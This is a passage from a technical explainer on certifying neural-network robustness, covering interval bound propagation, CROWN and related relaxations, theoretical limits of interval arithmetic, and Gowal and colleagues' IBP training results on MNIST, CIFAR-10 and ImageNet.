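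*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduces CROWN, which bounds each activation with its own lower and upper lines. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line is λ(t − l), as before. The lower line is st, with a slope s between 0 and 1 that the verifier can choose separately for each unit. To find a lower bound on the margin, CROWN writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden units, then replaces each unit with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer. Repeating this step layer by layer gives a linear function of the input, and the affine rule gives its exact minimum over the ball. CROWN thus extends elision from the last layer to the whole network.

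The function x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] shows how the methods differ. Its true range is [−1, 0], and the single ReLU is undecided, with λ = 1/2.

| Method | What replaces ReLU(x) | Bounds on x − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | the interval [0, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| Zonotope | x/2 + 1/4 + e/4 | [−1, 0.5] |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | between 0 and (x + 1)/2 | [−1, 1] |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | between x and (x + 1)/2 | [−1, 0] |

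The extra precision requires much more computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, IBP needs about two million multiplications. A zonotope has a column in G for every shared variable, starting with one for each input pixel and gaining another for each undecided ReLU. With 1,000 columns, computing WG takes a billion multiplications. CROWN needs a similar number when it bounds all the units of a layer at once, because it carries one row of coefficients backwards for each unit. It also needs l and u for the hidden units before it can draw their lines, so it either repeats the backward pass for every hidden layer or takes these bounds from a faster method such as IBP.

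### Can a better network avoid the loss?

A different way to get tight bounds is to keep IBP and change the network. Two networks that compute the same function can have very different boxes. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and then stays there. So does

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 1)).

On [0, 1], the inner ReLU lies in [1, 2], so the outer one receives [−1, 0] and returns exactly 0. IBP then gives the correct answer, 1. Both networks use two ReLUs, but the second applies them in series, so IBP never subtracts one unit from another that depends on the same input. The outer ReLU also cuts off the part of the interval that would make the result exceed 1.

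Linear networks cannot clip anything in this way, so IBP is always exact for them only if their weights meet a special condition. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box for a two-layer linear network if and only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign, ignoring paths that contain a zero weight. The sign of a path is the sign of the product of its two weights. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some others, but it is still a severe restriction. If neither the combined matrix nor the two layers contain a zero, the signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix determine all the rest. A 10 × 10 matrix therefore has only 19 free signs out of 100.

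ReLU networks have much more freedom. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved a result about them that holds for any number of inputs:

For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and for every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in that set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ (IBP bounds on B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

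where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B.

The network can depend on the tolerance δ, but the same network has to work for every box B. If B is a single point, IBP evaluates the network at that point, and the theorem becomes the classical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

Every trained network computes a continuous function, so it can serve as f. Baader and colleagues conclude that there is a second network that is just as accurate, and that IBP can certify it as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. This holds up to the tolerance δ. If the original network has a margin of 0.4 on some ball, for example, δ must be small enough to keep the second network's bounds positive there. Such a δ always exists for a finite set of balls with positive margins.

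The proof builds the network from horizontal slices of f. Each slice covers a band of values of height δ/2 and equals how far f has risen through that band, so the slices add up to f minus its minimum. A small network approximates each slice by clipping its output to [0, 1] and then multiplying it by δ/2. It therefore adds at most δ/2 to the width of the final interval, however loose the bounds inside it are.

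Each slice network is a clipped sum of "bumps". A bump equals 1 on one rectangular block of a fine grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points. Each slice has bumps for blocks of every size on which f lies above the slice. If f is well above the slice throughout an input box B, one of these blocks contains B, and IBP gives its bump the exact value 1. The other bumps cannot be negative, so the sum is at least 1 and clipping makes it exactly 1. If f is well below the slice throughout B, every bump is exactly 0. Therefore, only slices near the true minimum and maximum of f on B can introduce an error, and there are few enough of them that the total error stays within δ at each end.

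Blocks of all sizes are necessary because a box can cover many grid cells. With a separate bump for each cell, no single bump would equal 1 on the whole box, and IBP's bounds would not capture the fact that, at every point in the box, at least one bump is on.

Baader and colleagues work through f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], with five slices and δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], the range of f is [−2, 2], and IBP on the network returns [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is below the maximum of f because the network only approximates f, but it is still sound for the network.

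### What such a network would cost

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends the theorem from ReLU to any activation function that can be used to build a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides. This includes almost every activation function in use. Sigmoid and tanh already have this shape, and ReLU can produce it through the combination ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. A steep enough version of such a function is close to a step function, and differences of steps can replace the bumps.

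The new construction also needs fewer ReLUs per bump, 4m + 2 instead of 10m − 3 for m inputs. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, that is 3,138 instead of 7,837. But the number of bumps still grows exponentially with m. Even a grid that divides each pixel's range in two has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶.

The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient general construction exists. The task is to estimate each end of a given network's output range to within δ, when the inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is 1/2 or more, estimating both ends as 1/2 always works. For every smaller δ, the problem is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the range would therefore be enough to determine whether the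 formula can be satisfied.

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can convert every network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, because running IBP once on the converted network would solve the range problem. Like the hardness of verification, this is a worst-case result, so training may still find a suitable network for a particular task.

### Limits that no network escapes

The same three researchers later proved that some looseness always remains. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, use three points on a line: −2 and 2 with the label −1, and 0 with the label +1. A positive output means +1 and a negative output means −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so balls of any radius ε < 1 around them do not touch. The theorem states:

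No feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows IBP to prove the correct label on the balls around all three points for every ε < 1.

The proof assumes that such a network f exists. Its output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include this value. So some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 has IBP bounds that include 0. A ball around 0 with a radius just below 1 contains [a, b], and its IBP bounds are at least as wide, so they include 0 as well. This contradicts the assumption that IBP proves a positive output on every such ball.

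A family of small networks makes the theorem concrete. For any c from 0 up to but not including 1, let

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − c) − k·ReLU(−x − c), with k = 1/(1 − c).

The output is 1 between −c and c and falls to 0 at −1 and 1, so the network is robust at all three points for every ε < 1. IBP proves this for the two outer points. Around the middle point, at most one of the ReLUs can be positive for any x, but IBP subtracts the maximum of each. For ε > c, this gives a lower bound of 1 − 2k(ε − c), which is positive only if ε < (1 + c)/2.

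| c | Slope k | IBP certifies the middle point for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ε < 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | ε < 0.95 |
| 0.98 | 50 | ε < 0.99 |

For every radius below 1, some network in the family works, but no single network works for all of them. The three-point theorem is therefore compatible with universal approximation, which fixes the tolerance δ before choosing the network. As the radius ε approaches 1, the true margin at the middle point approaches 0 and eventually falls below any fixed δ. In the three-point theorem, one network must handle all these margins, however small.

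Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. Their data are k points on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −1 and +1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. For any radius α with 0 < α ≤ 1, if k is at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5, no network with one hidden layer has IBP bounds that prove the correct label within α of every point. Nine points are enough to rule out every such network at α = 0.5, and 25 are enough at α = 0.1. The limit holds for any number of hidden units, even when α is small compared with the spacing of the points.

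To go from −1 to +1 and back, the output has to change slope at every point, and each change requires hidden units. A ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on at all the points further right. Other ReLUs can cancel its effect on the output, but IBP adds up the absolute slopes of all these ReLUs. Towards one end of the row, the total is so large that the interval around an output of ±1 includes 0.

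One hidden layer is enough to classify any finite set of labelled points on a line robustly if no interval proof is needed. Mirman and colleagues give a formula for such a network, which is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance between points. The universal approximation theorem avoids the problem by using more layers to clip bumps to [0, 1]. Clipping takes ReLUs in series, and afterwards the slopes inside a bump can no longer add to the slopes elsewhere.

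Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of trained networks. At the time, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was about 60%, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because a benchmark fixes the radius in advance. If the balls around training images of two classes do not touch, some continuous function is +1 on all the balls of one class and −1 on all the balls of the other. By the universal approximation theorem with δ = 1/2, IBP can then certify some network on all of these balls. Interval arithmetic therefore does not rule out such a network, although the network may be impossibly large, training may not find it, and it may do badly on new images.

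### Exact bounds and tighter relaxations

Tighter relaxations have similar limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study when bounds can be exact instead of nearly exact. They consider continuous functions made of straight or flat pieces, which are the functions ReLU networks compute. They say a relaxation can express such a function precisely if some finite ReLU network computes the function and the relaxation gives that network's exact minimum and maximum on every box.

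Besides IBP and CROWN, they study the triangle relaxation, which uses both lower lines, 0 and t, and the upper line λ(t − l). This is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but the number of constraints can grow exponentially with depth. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs in a layer jointly. The table shows whether each relaxation can precisely express every function of the given kind.

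| Relaxation | One input, never changes direction | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN, fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | not covered |

IBP succeeds on functions that only rise or only fall because these functions are sums of clipped steps like the one above. All the steps reach their minimum at the same end of the interval, so adding their bounds does not loosen the result. IBP fails on |x|, which equals 1 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues' result on repeated values implies that, for any network that computes |x|, the IBP bounds include 1 on some interval strictly between −1 and 1, even though |x| is less than 1 there.

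A tighter relaxation can also be exact for more of the networks that compute the same function. A convex function with n straight pieces has n − 1 bends. We can write it as a linear function plus one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. If one of the pieces is flat, CROWN with a lower slope of 0 is exact only for the network in which every ReLU is active on the side of its bend away from the flat piece.

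With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation gives a loose upper bound for a function as simple as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1. IBP adds the upper bounds of y and the ReLU, which are both 1, and gets 2. The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with its upper line, (x − y + 1)/2, so the sum becomes (x + y + 1)/2. This sum has a maximum of 1.5, at x = y = 1.

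Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has such an error on some box. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either switches exactly on the diagonal or does not switch at all. Within that neighbourhood, replacing the whole network with a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) does not loosen the triangle bounds. The result is the same network as before, whose upper bound on a square of side s along the diagonal is too high by s/2. The exact maximum is easy to find without any relaxation, since max(x, y) is largest when both inputs are at their upper bounds.

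## How did Gowal and colleagues train networks with interval bounds?

The universal approximation theorem implies that networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist, but not that training can find them. The early evidence was discouraging. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) computed layer-by-layer interval bounds for an untrained network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.05, the first logit varied between 1.81 and 1.85, but its interval ran from −11.68 to 13.47, roughly 600 times as wide. They called such bounds "essentially vacuous" and saw little use for them in robust classification.

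In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported that networks trained with these bounds had the lowest certified errors yet on several standard benchmarks. The conference version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, appeared in 2019.

### Certified training before IBP

Wong and Kolter trained networks with the triangle relaxation. Under this relaxation, finding the smallest margin over a wrong class is a linear program, and solving one for every image and class at every training step would take far too long. But every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Training therefore needs only a reasonably good dual solution, and Wong and Kolter found a formula for one.

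Evaluating the formula takes one backward pass through the network. The pass starts with the coefficients that define the margin and multiplies them by the transpose of each weight matrix in turn. A ReLU that is always on leaves its coefficient unchanged, and one that is always off sets it to zero. An undecided ReLU with input bounds l and u multiplies its coefficient by λ = u/(u − l) and may subtract a constant from the bound. The pass ends with a linear function of the input, and the affine rule gives its minimum over the ball. CROWN gives the same bound if the lower line of every undecided ReLU has slope λ.

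Most of the computation goes into l and u, which the method computes for every hidden unit in the same way, one layer at a time. This takes a pass for each input pixel and another for each undecided ReLU. Training an MNIST network with two convolutional layers took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The trained network had a clean error of 1.80% and a certified error of 5.82% at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter could compare this with only one other certified error, 35%, from a method for networks with a single hidden layer.

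Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had already trained networks with boxes in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Their system, DiffAI, propagates sets through a network during training and minimises a loss computed from the result. It offers several ways to propagate the sets, some faster and some more precise. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), another paper on the system, describes Gowal and colleagues' method as a use of DiffAI's technique.

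Gowal and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work, but report that IBP on its own makes training difficult and unstable. They changed the loss, elided the last layer when computing bounds, and increased ε gradually during training. Because IBP takes little compute, they could also train larger networks and do more tuning.

### The loss

The training loss has two parts:

L = κ·L_fit + (1 − κ)·L_spec.

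L_fit is the ordinary cross-entropy at the unperturbed image. L_spec is the cross-entropy of the worst-case logits, which consist of the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, balances fitting the data against certifying the predictions.

In the small worked network with ε = 0.15, IBP bounded the logit of the correct class a by [0.2, 1.3] and that of class b by [−0.8, 0.3]. The worst-case logits are therefore 0.2 and 0.3, and

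L_spec = log(1 + e^(0.3 − 0.2)) = 0.74.

Elision lowers this value. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so the worst-case logits can be 0 for the correct class y and d_i, the upper bound on f_i − f_y, for every other class i. In the example, d_b = −0.4, so L_spec falls to log(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.51. The clean margin of 1.0 gives L_fit = 0.31, and with κ = 1/2 the total loss is 0.41.

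With more than two classes, the certified part is

L_spec = log(1 + Σ_i e^(d_i)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. This is at least the true worst-case loss, and it can be larger even if every d_i is exact, because different wrong classes may reach their highest scores at different inputs.

DiffAI instead applied a softplus loss, log(1 + e^(d_i)), to each wrong class separately. The losses are identical with two classes, but with more, cross-entropy concentrates on the wrong classes that come closest to winning. If one wrong class has d = 3 and another has d = 0, the gradient of cross-entropy is 20 times as large for the first as for the second, while the gradient of softplus is only 1.9 times as large.

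### The schedules for κ and ε

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, so the loss is the ordinary one. After a warm-up period, ε rises linearly to a target value, ε_train, while κ falls linearly to its final value. Gowal and colleagues tried final κ values of 0 and 1/2 and kept the better result. They found that 1/2 worked well on all their datasets.

On MNIST, training took 60,000 steps, each on a batch of 100 images. The warm-up lasted 2,000 steps, and ε and κ then changed over the next 10,000. For example, with ε_train = 0.4 and a final κ of 1/2, ε is 0.2 and κ is 0.75 at step 7,000.

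Gowal and colleagues increase ε slowly because the boxes explode in untrained networks, a problem they found to be worse in larger networks. As long as no ReLU changes state, the radius of every box is proportional to ε, so a tiny ε keeps the worst-case logits close to the ordinary ones, and training can tighten the bounds before ε grows. Wong and Kolter had used a milder version of this schedule. Some of their MNIST networks failed to converge at ε = 0.1, depending on the random initial weights, but all converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 over the first half of training.

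Gowal and colleagues call their procedure stable, and ten large MNIST networks trained from different starting weights gave similar results. But *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training with IBP can be unstable because the bounds are very loose at first. Gowal and colleagues had already suggested using tighter relaxations early in training for deeper and wider networks.

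The target ε_train can be larger than the test radius. This does not weaken the proof, because a certificate for a larger ball also covers every smaller ball with the same centre. The larger training radius also leaves a margin that helps on new images, since a network that only just satisfies the bounds on its training images will fail to satisfy them on many test images. The best MNIST results at ε = 0.1 came from training at 0.2, and the best at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all came from training at 0.4. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Gowal and colleagues set ε_train 10% above the test radius.

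### Certified errors in 2018

Gowal and colleagues used three convolutional networks, which had about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. They trained them with IBP, with ordinary training, with adversarial training and with a faster version of the dual method that Wong, Kolter and two co-authors had published earlier in 2018, but could not scale the dual method to the largest network.

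For the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained themselves, the certified errors below come from a complete verifier with a time limit. The "earlier published" column gives the figures other researchers reported for their own networks, usually from an incomplete verifier.

| Dataset and ε | Earlier published certified error | Dual method, clean error | Dual method, certified error | IBP, clean error | IBP, certified error |
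|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 10.21% | 3.22% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 37.56% | 18.10% | 37.96% | 14.82% | 37.60% |

IBP helped most at large radii. Its certified error on MNIST at radius 0.3 was 8.05%, less than half the earlier 19.32%. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it was 67.96%, about ten points below the earlier 78.22%. The CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out the 73.33% that Dvijotham and others had obtained at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. Compared with that result, the improvement is about five percentage points instead of ten.

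Part of the improvement on MNIST at ε = 0.1, from 3.67% to 2.23%, comes from the change of verifier. The published 3.67% was computed with an incomplete verifier. When Gowal and colleagues retrained a network with the dual method and ran the complete verifier on it, they got 3.01%.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the dual method's published certified error was 46.11%, lower than IBP's 49.98%, even though IBP used a much larger network. With the medium-sized architecture, the dual method's published error was 46.59% and IBP's was 54.78%. In Gowal and colleagues' experience, the dual method works better when the radius is small.

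They also compared IBP with DiffAI's published results on CIFAR-10 at about 2/255. DiffAI's certified errors were about 65% for small networks and 76% for medium ones, against 56% and 55% for IBP. The architectures were not identical, and Mirman and colleagues had tested only 500 images.

IBP's speed made the large networks practical to train. At the speeds Gowal and colleagues measured on the small MNIST network, 100 epochs take about six minutes with IBP and 3 hours 20 minutes with the dual method. The best CIFAR-10 results still took 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's tensor processing units, which are chips designed for machine learning. With 350 epochs and smaller batches, the certified error at 8/255 rose from 67.96% to 71.70%.

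Adversarial training usually gave lower errors under attack than IBP, but without a proof of robustness. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, PGD raised the error of the adversarially trained network to 3.73% and that of the IBP network to 6.12%. The complete verifier could not prove anything useful about the adversarially trained network within its time limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network had an error of 65.23% under attack, compared with 75.95% for the adversarially trained networks in the experiment. The best adversarially trained network from other work had an error of 52.96% under a weaker attack, compared with 60.1% for IBP under the same attack.

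Gowal and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after reducing the images to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, IBP alone gave a certified error of 93.87%. No one had certified a network on ImageNet before, and the result was not trivial, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would have an error of 99.9%. But the network's clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training. Adversarial training gave a clean error of 51.52% and an error of 70.03% under attack, so that network classified about 30% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 9% for the IBP network.

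### How tight the boxes became

Gowal and colleagues computed each trained network's certified error with IBP alone to check whether its boxes were tighter than those of a random network. If they were still as loose, IBP would certify almost nothing, and nearly all the certification would be left to the complete verifier.

| Dataset and ε | IBP alone | Complete verifier | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
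| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, up to ten minutes of search per image certified only 16 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP did. Training had produced weights for which IBP's simple bounds were nearly as good as an exhaustive search.

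The bounds were much looser on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the complete verifier certified 590 images that IBP could not. This is also the setting in which the dual method won. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP's error is almost a third higher than the complete verifier's, although the absolute difference is small. The bounds are probably looser in these settings because a small ε already keeps the boxes fairly narrow, so L_spec puts less pressure on the weights to tighten them.

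The comparison may understate how loose IBP's bounds are, because images that the complete verifier could not decide in time were counted as errors. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, PGD found errors on 6.12% of the images, so the true error rate is between 6.12% and 8.05%, and IBP's 8.21% could be up to 2.1 points too high. The table also shows only whether IBP reaches a proof, and a network with large margins can be certified even with fairly loose bounds.

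To show the bounds tightening in a smaller experiment, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units to classify 13 random points in a square at ε = 0.08. They densely sampled the ball around one point and plotted the outputs inside the IBP box. The box was far too large before training and fitted the outputs more closely after 200 and 800 steps.

After training, the first layer's convolutional filters also had very few large weights. The affine rule r′ = |W|r may explain this, because every nonzero weight widens the next box, so a weight that does little for the prediction hurts the bounds more than it helps. Gowal and colleagues conclude that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, and that larger networks are therefore often preferable.

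### Which changes mattered

Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 with each loss, both with and without elision, to separate the effects of the changes. They repeated each combination ten times. The table gives the median certified error, computed with IBP.

| Loss | Elision | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | no | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
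| Softplus | yes | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy | no | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy | yes | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

All of these runs used the schedule for ε. Without it, no network trained successfully, and the best accuracy was 11.35%, which a network could reach by labelling every image in the MNIST test set "1".

Replacing softplus with cross-entropy lowered the error by about two points on the medium and large networks. Elision lowered the error by 3.9 points on the small network with softplus, but by less than 0.1 points on the larger networks with cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues add that elision tends to make repeated runs more consistent. The spread of their results supports this for the medium and large networks but not for the small one.

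Network size had a larger effect than either change. With both changes in place, going from the small to the large network lowered the error by 8.6 points. Some of IBP's advantage over slower methods therefore came from its ability to train larger networks. The study did not test the schedule for κ separately.

The reported results were also somewhat better than a typical run. The large network in the main comparison had an IBP error of 15.01% at this radius. In the ablation, the median error with the same loss and elision was 16.33%, and three-quarters of the runs had an error of at least 16.00%.

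### The loss of clean accuracy

IBP training made networks much less accurate on unperturbed colour images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassified 16.66% of them, while the IBP networks for 2/255 and 8/255 misclassified 29.84% and 50.51%. The increase in error was much smaller on MNIST, from 0.65% with ordinary training to 1.66% for the network trained at ε = 0.4.

The loss of clean accuracy became the main complaint about certified training. A week after Gowal and colleagues posted their results, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MixTrain*, argued that certified training required too much computation and sacrificed too much accuracy for practical use. On CIFAR-10 at about 2/255, a medium-sized network trained with their own method had a clean error of 22.1%, almost eight points lower than that of the large IBP network, but its certified error was about 58%, eight points higher.

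## Why can training on looser bounds beat training on tighter ones?

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so one would expect a tighter bound to produce a better network. But at large radii IBP beat the dual method, whose bounds are much tighter on ordinary networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, checked whether the same happens with other relaxations. They trained identical networks with five relaxations, and certified each network with the relaxation they had used in training. Besides IBP and CROWN, they tested:

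- DeepZ, a zonotope method that gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's dual method
- hBox, which tracks how units depend on one another through affine layers but replaces every undecided ReLU with the interval [0, u]
- CROWN-IBP (R), which bounds the hidden units with IBP and the output with CROWN.

The tightness column gives the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, computed with each relaxation on an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way. The other columns give certified accuracy after training convolutional networks, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

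| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

IBP has the loosest bounds and the best result in every column. The only exception is a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, where CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% and IBP certified 40.4%.

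On any network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. IBP training found an MNIST network on which IBP certifies 86.8% of the images, so hBox would certify at least that many on the same network. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so better weights existed and gradient descent did not find them.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous, so a tiny change in a weight can shift the bound a lot.

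Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and training can change only w. For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input can be negative or positive, and the true minimum of the output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. When w ≤ 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 1. When w > 0, it uses slope 1 and the lower bound is w. The bound therefore drops suddenly from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0.

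*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to minimize the bound in this example. From w = 0.5, each step lowers both w and the bound, until a step takes w below 0. There the bound jumps to 1 and is flat, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot move w back.

hBox has jumps for a different reason. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x + w) and the output is their difference, which is always 0. While the ReLUs are undecided, hBox gives each the interval [0, 1 + w], so the lower bound on the output is −(1 + w). This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the ReLUs are always on, hBox treats them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. Training that tries to raise the bound from w = 0.9 would lower w, moving away from the exact bound just beyond 1. IBP has no jump here because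 its bound stays at −2 when the ReLUs are always on.

The second cause is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Take ReLU(x + δ), where x is again in [−1, 1] and δ is a change made in training. While the ReLU is undecided, λ = (1 + δ)/2, and the minimum of DeepZ's lower line is

λ(δ − 1) = (δ² − 1)/2.

This bound is lowest at δ = 0 and rises on either side. Training to raise the bound will therefore increase δ if it starts above 0 and decrease it if it starts below, so the result depends on the starting point. IBP's lower bound is max(0, δ − 1), which has two straight pieces.

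In a larger network, each undecided ReLU contributes a fraction λ = u/(u − l), and later layers add and multiply these fractions. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the highest power of δ that can appear when the first layer's weights move by δ along the gradient. For two hidden layers of 100 units, their formulas give 1 for IBP and hBox, up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP (R), and up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. These powers are worst-case limits, but functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

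| Relaxation | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | yes |
| hBox | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | no | no |
| DeepZ | yes | no |
| CROWN | no | no |

Only IBP has both favourable properties, which is consistent with it performing best. But the properties don't explain the ranking of the other four methods. CROWN-IBP (R) has neither property and still did better than DeepZ on all four datasets.

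In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues changed IBP itself, widening every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount ω at each end. They also made versions that widen the intervals by an amount varying between 0 and ω, with jumps at regular spacings. These are strictly tighter than the fixed version but discontinuous. With ω = 2 on MNIST, the fixed version, which is continuous, reached 73.4% certified accuracy. With one jump per unit of the bound's value, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%, so the tighter bounds more than made up for the jumps. It fell to 68.0% with 100 jumps per unit and to 11.3% with 1,000, no better than giving every image the same label.

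They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property usually harmed another. For example, always giving CROWN's lower line slope 1 at undecided ReLUs removes the jump that occurs when the slope switches, but creates a new jump where a ReLU becomes always off. Using the same line for ReLUs that are always off removes the new jump too, but makes the bounds much looser. Both versions did worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications beat IBP.

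Lee, Lee and colleagues reached a similar explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* by measuring how smooth the loss is during training. On CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 8/255, the training loss started at 0.85 for the dual method, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 1.64 for IBP. But by the end IBP had the lowest test error, at 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for the dual method and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP (R). The IBP loss varied less along the gradient direction, and its gradient changed less from one step to the next.

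Lee and colleagues trace the advantage of looser bounds to the slopes of the lines that replace each activation. CROWN and the dual method produce a linear function of the input, whose coefficients change as the weights change. IBP replaces each activation with two flat lines, so these coefficients are always 0. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the gradient can change between steps, and two of its three terms are zero for IBP. The proof assumes a degree of smoothness, but Jovanović and colleagues point out that discontinuous relaxations such as CROWN lack it.

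To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues designed a variant of CROWN-IBP (R) that uses slope 0 for more of the lower lines. It started with the same loss as CROWN-IBP (R), but its test error was 70.92%, lower than IBP's.

### Starting tight and finishing with IBP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, had already found a way to profit from tighter bounds. Their method, CROWN-IBP, works as follows at each training step:

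1. IBP computes l and u for every hidden unit in one forward pass, and also gives a lower bound on each margin.
2. CROWN takes l and u from IBP, and one backward pass from the margins gives a second lower bound on each margin.
3. The loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds, with weight β on the CROWN bound and 1 − β on the IBP bound.

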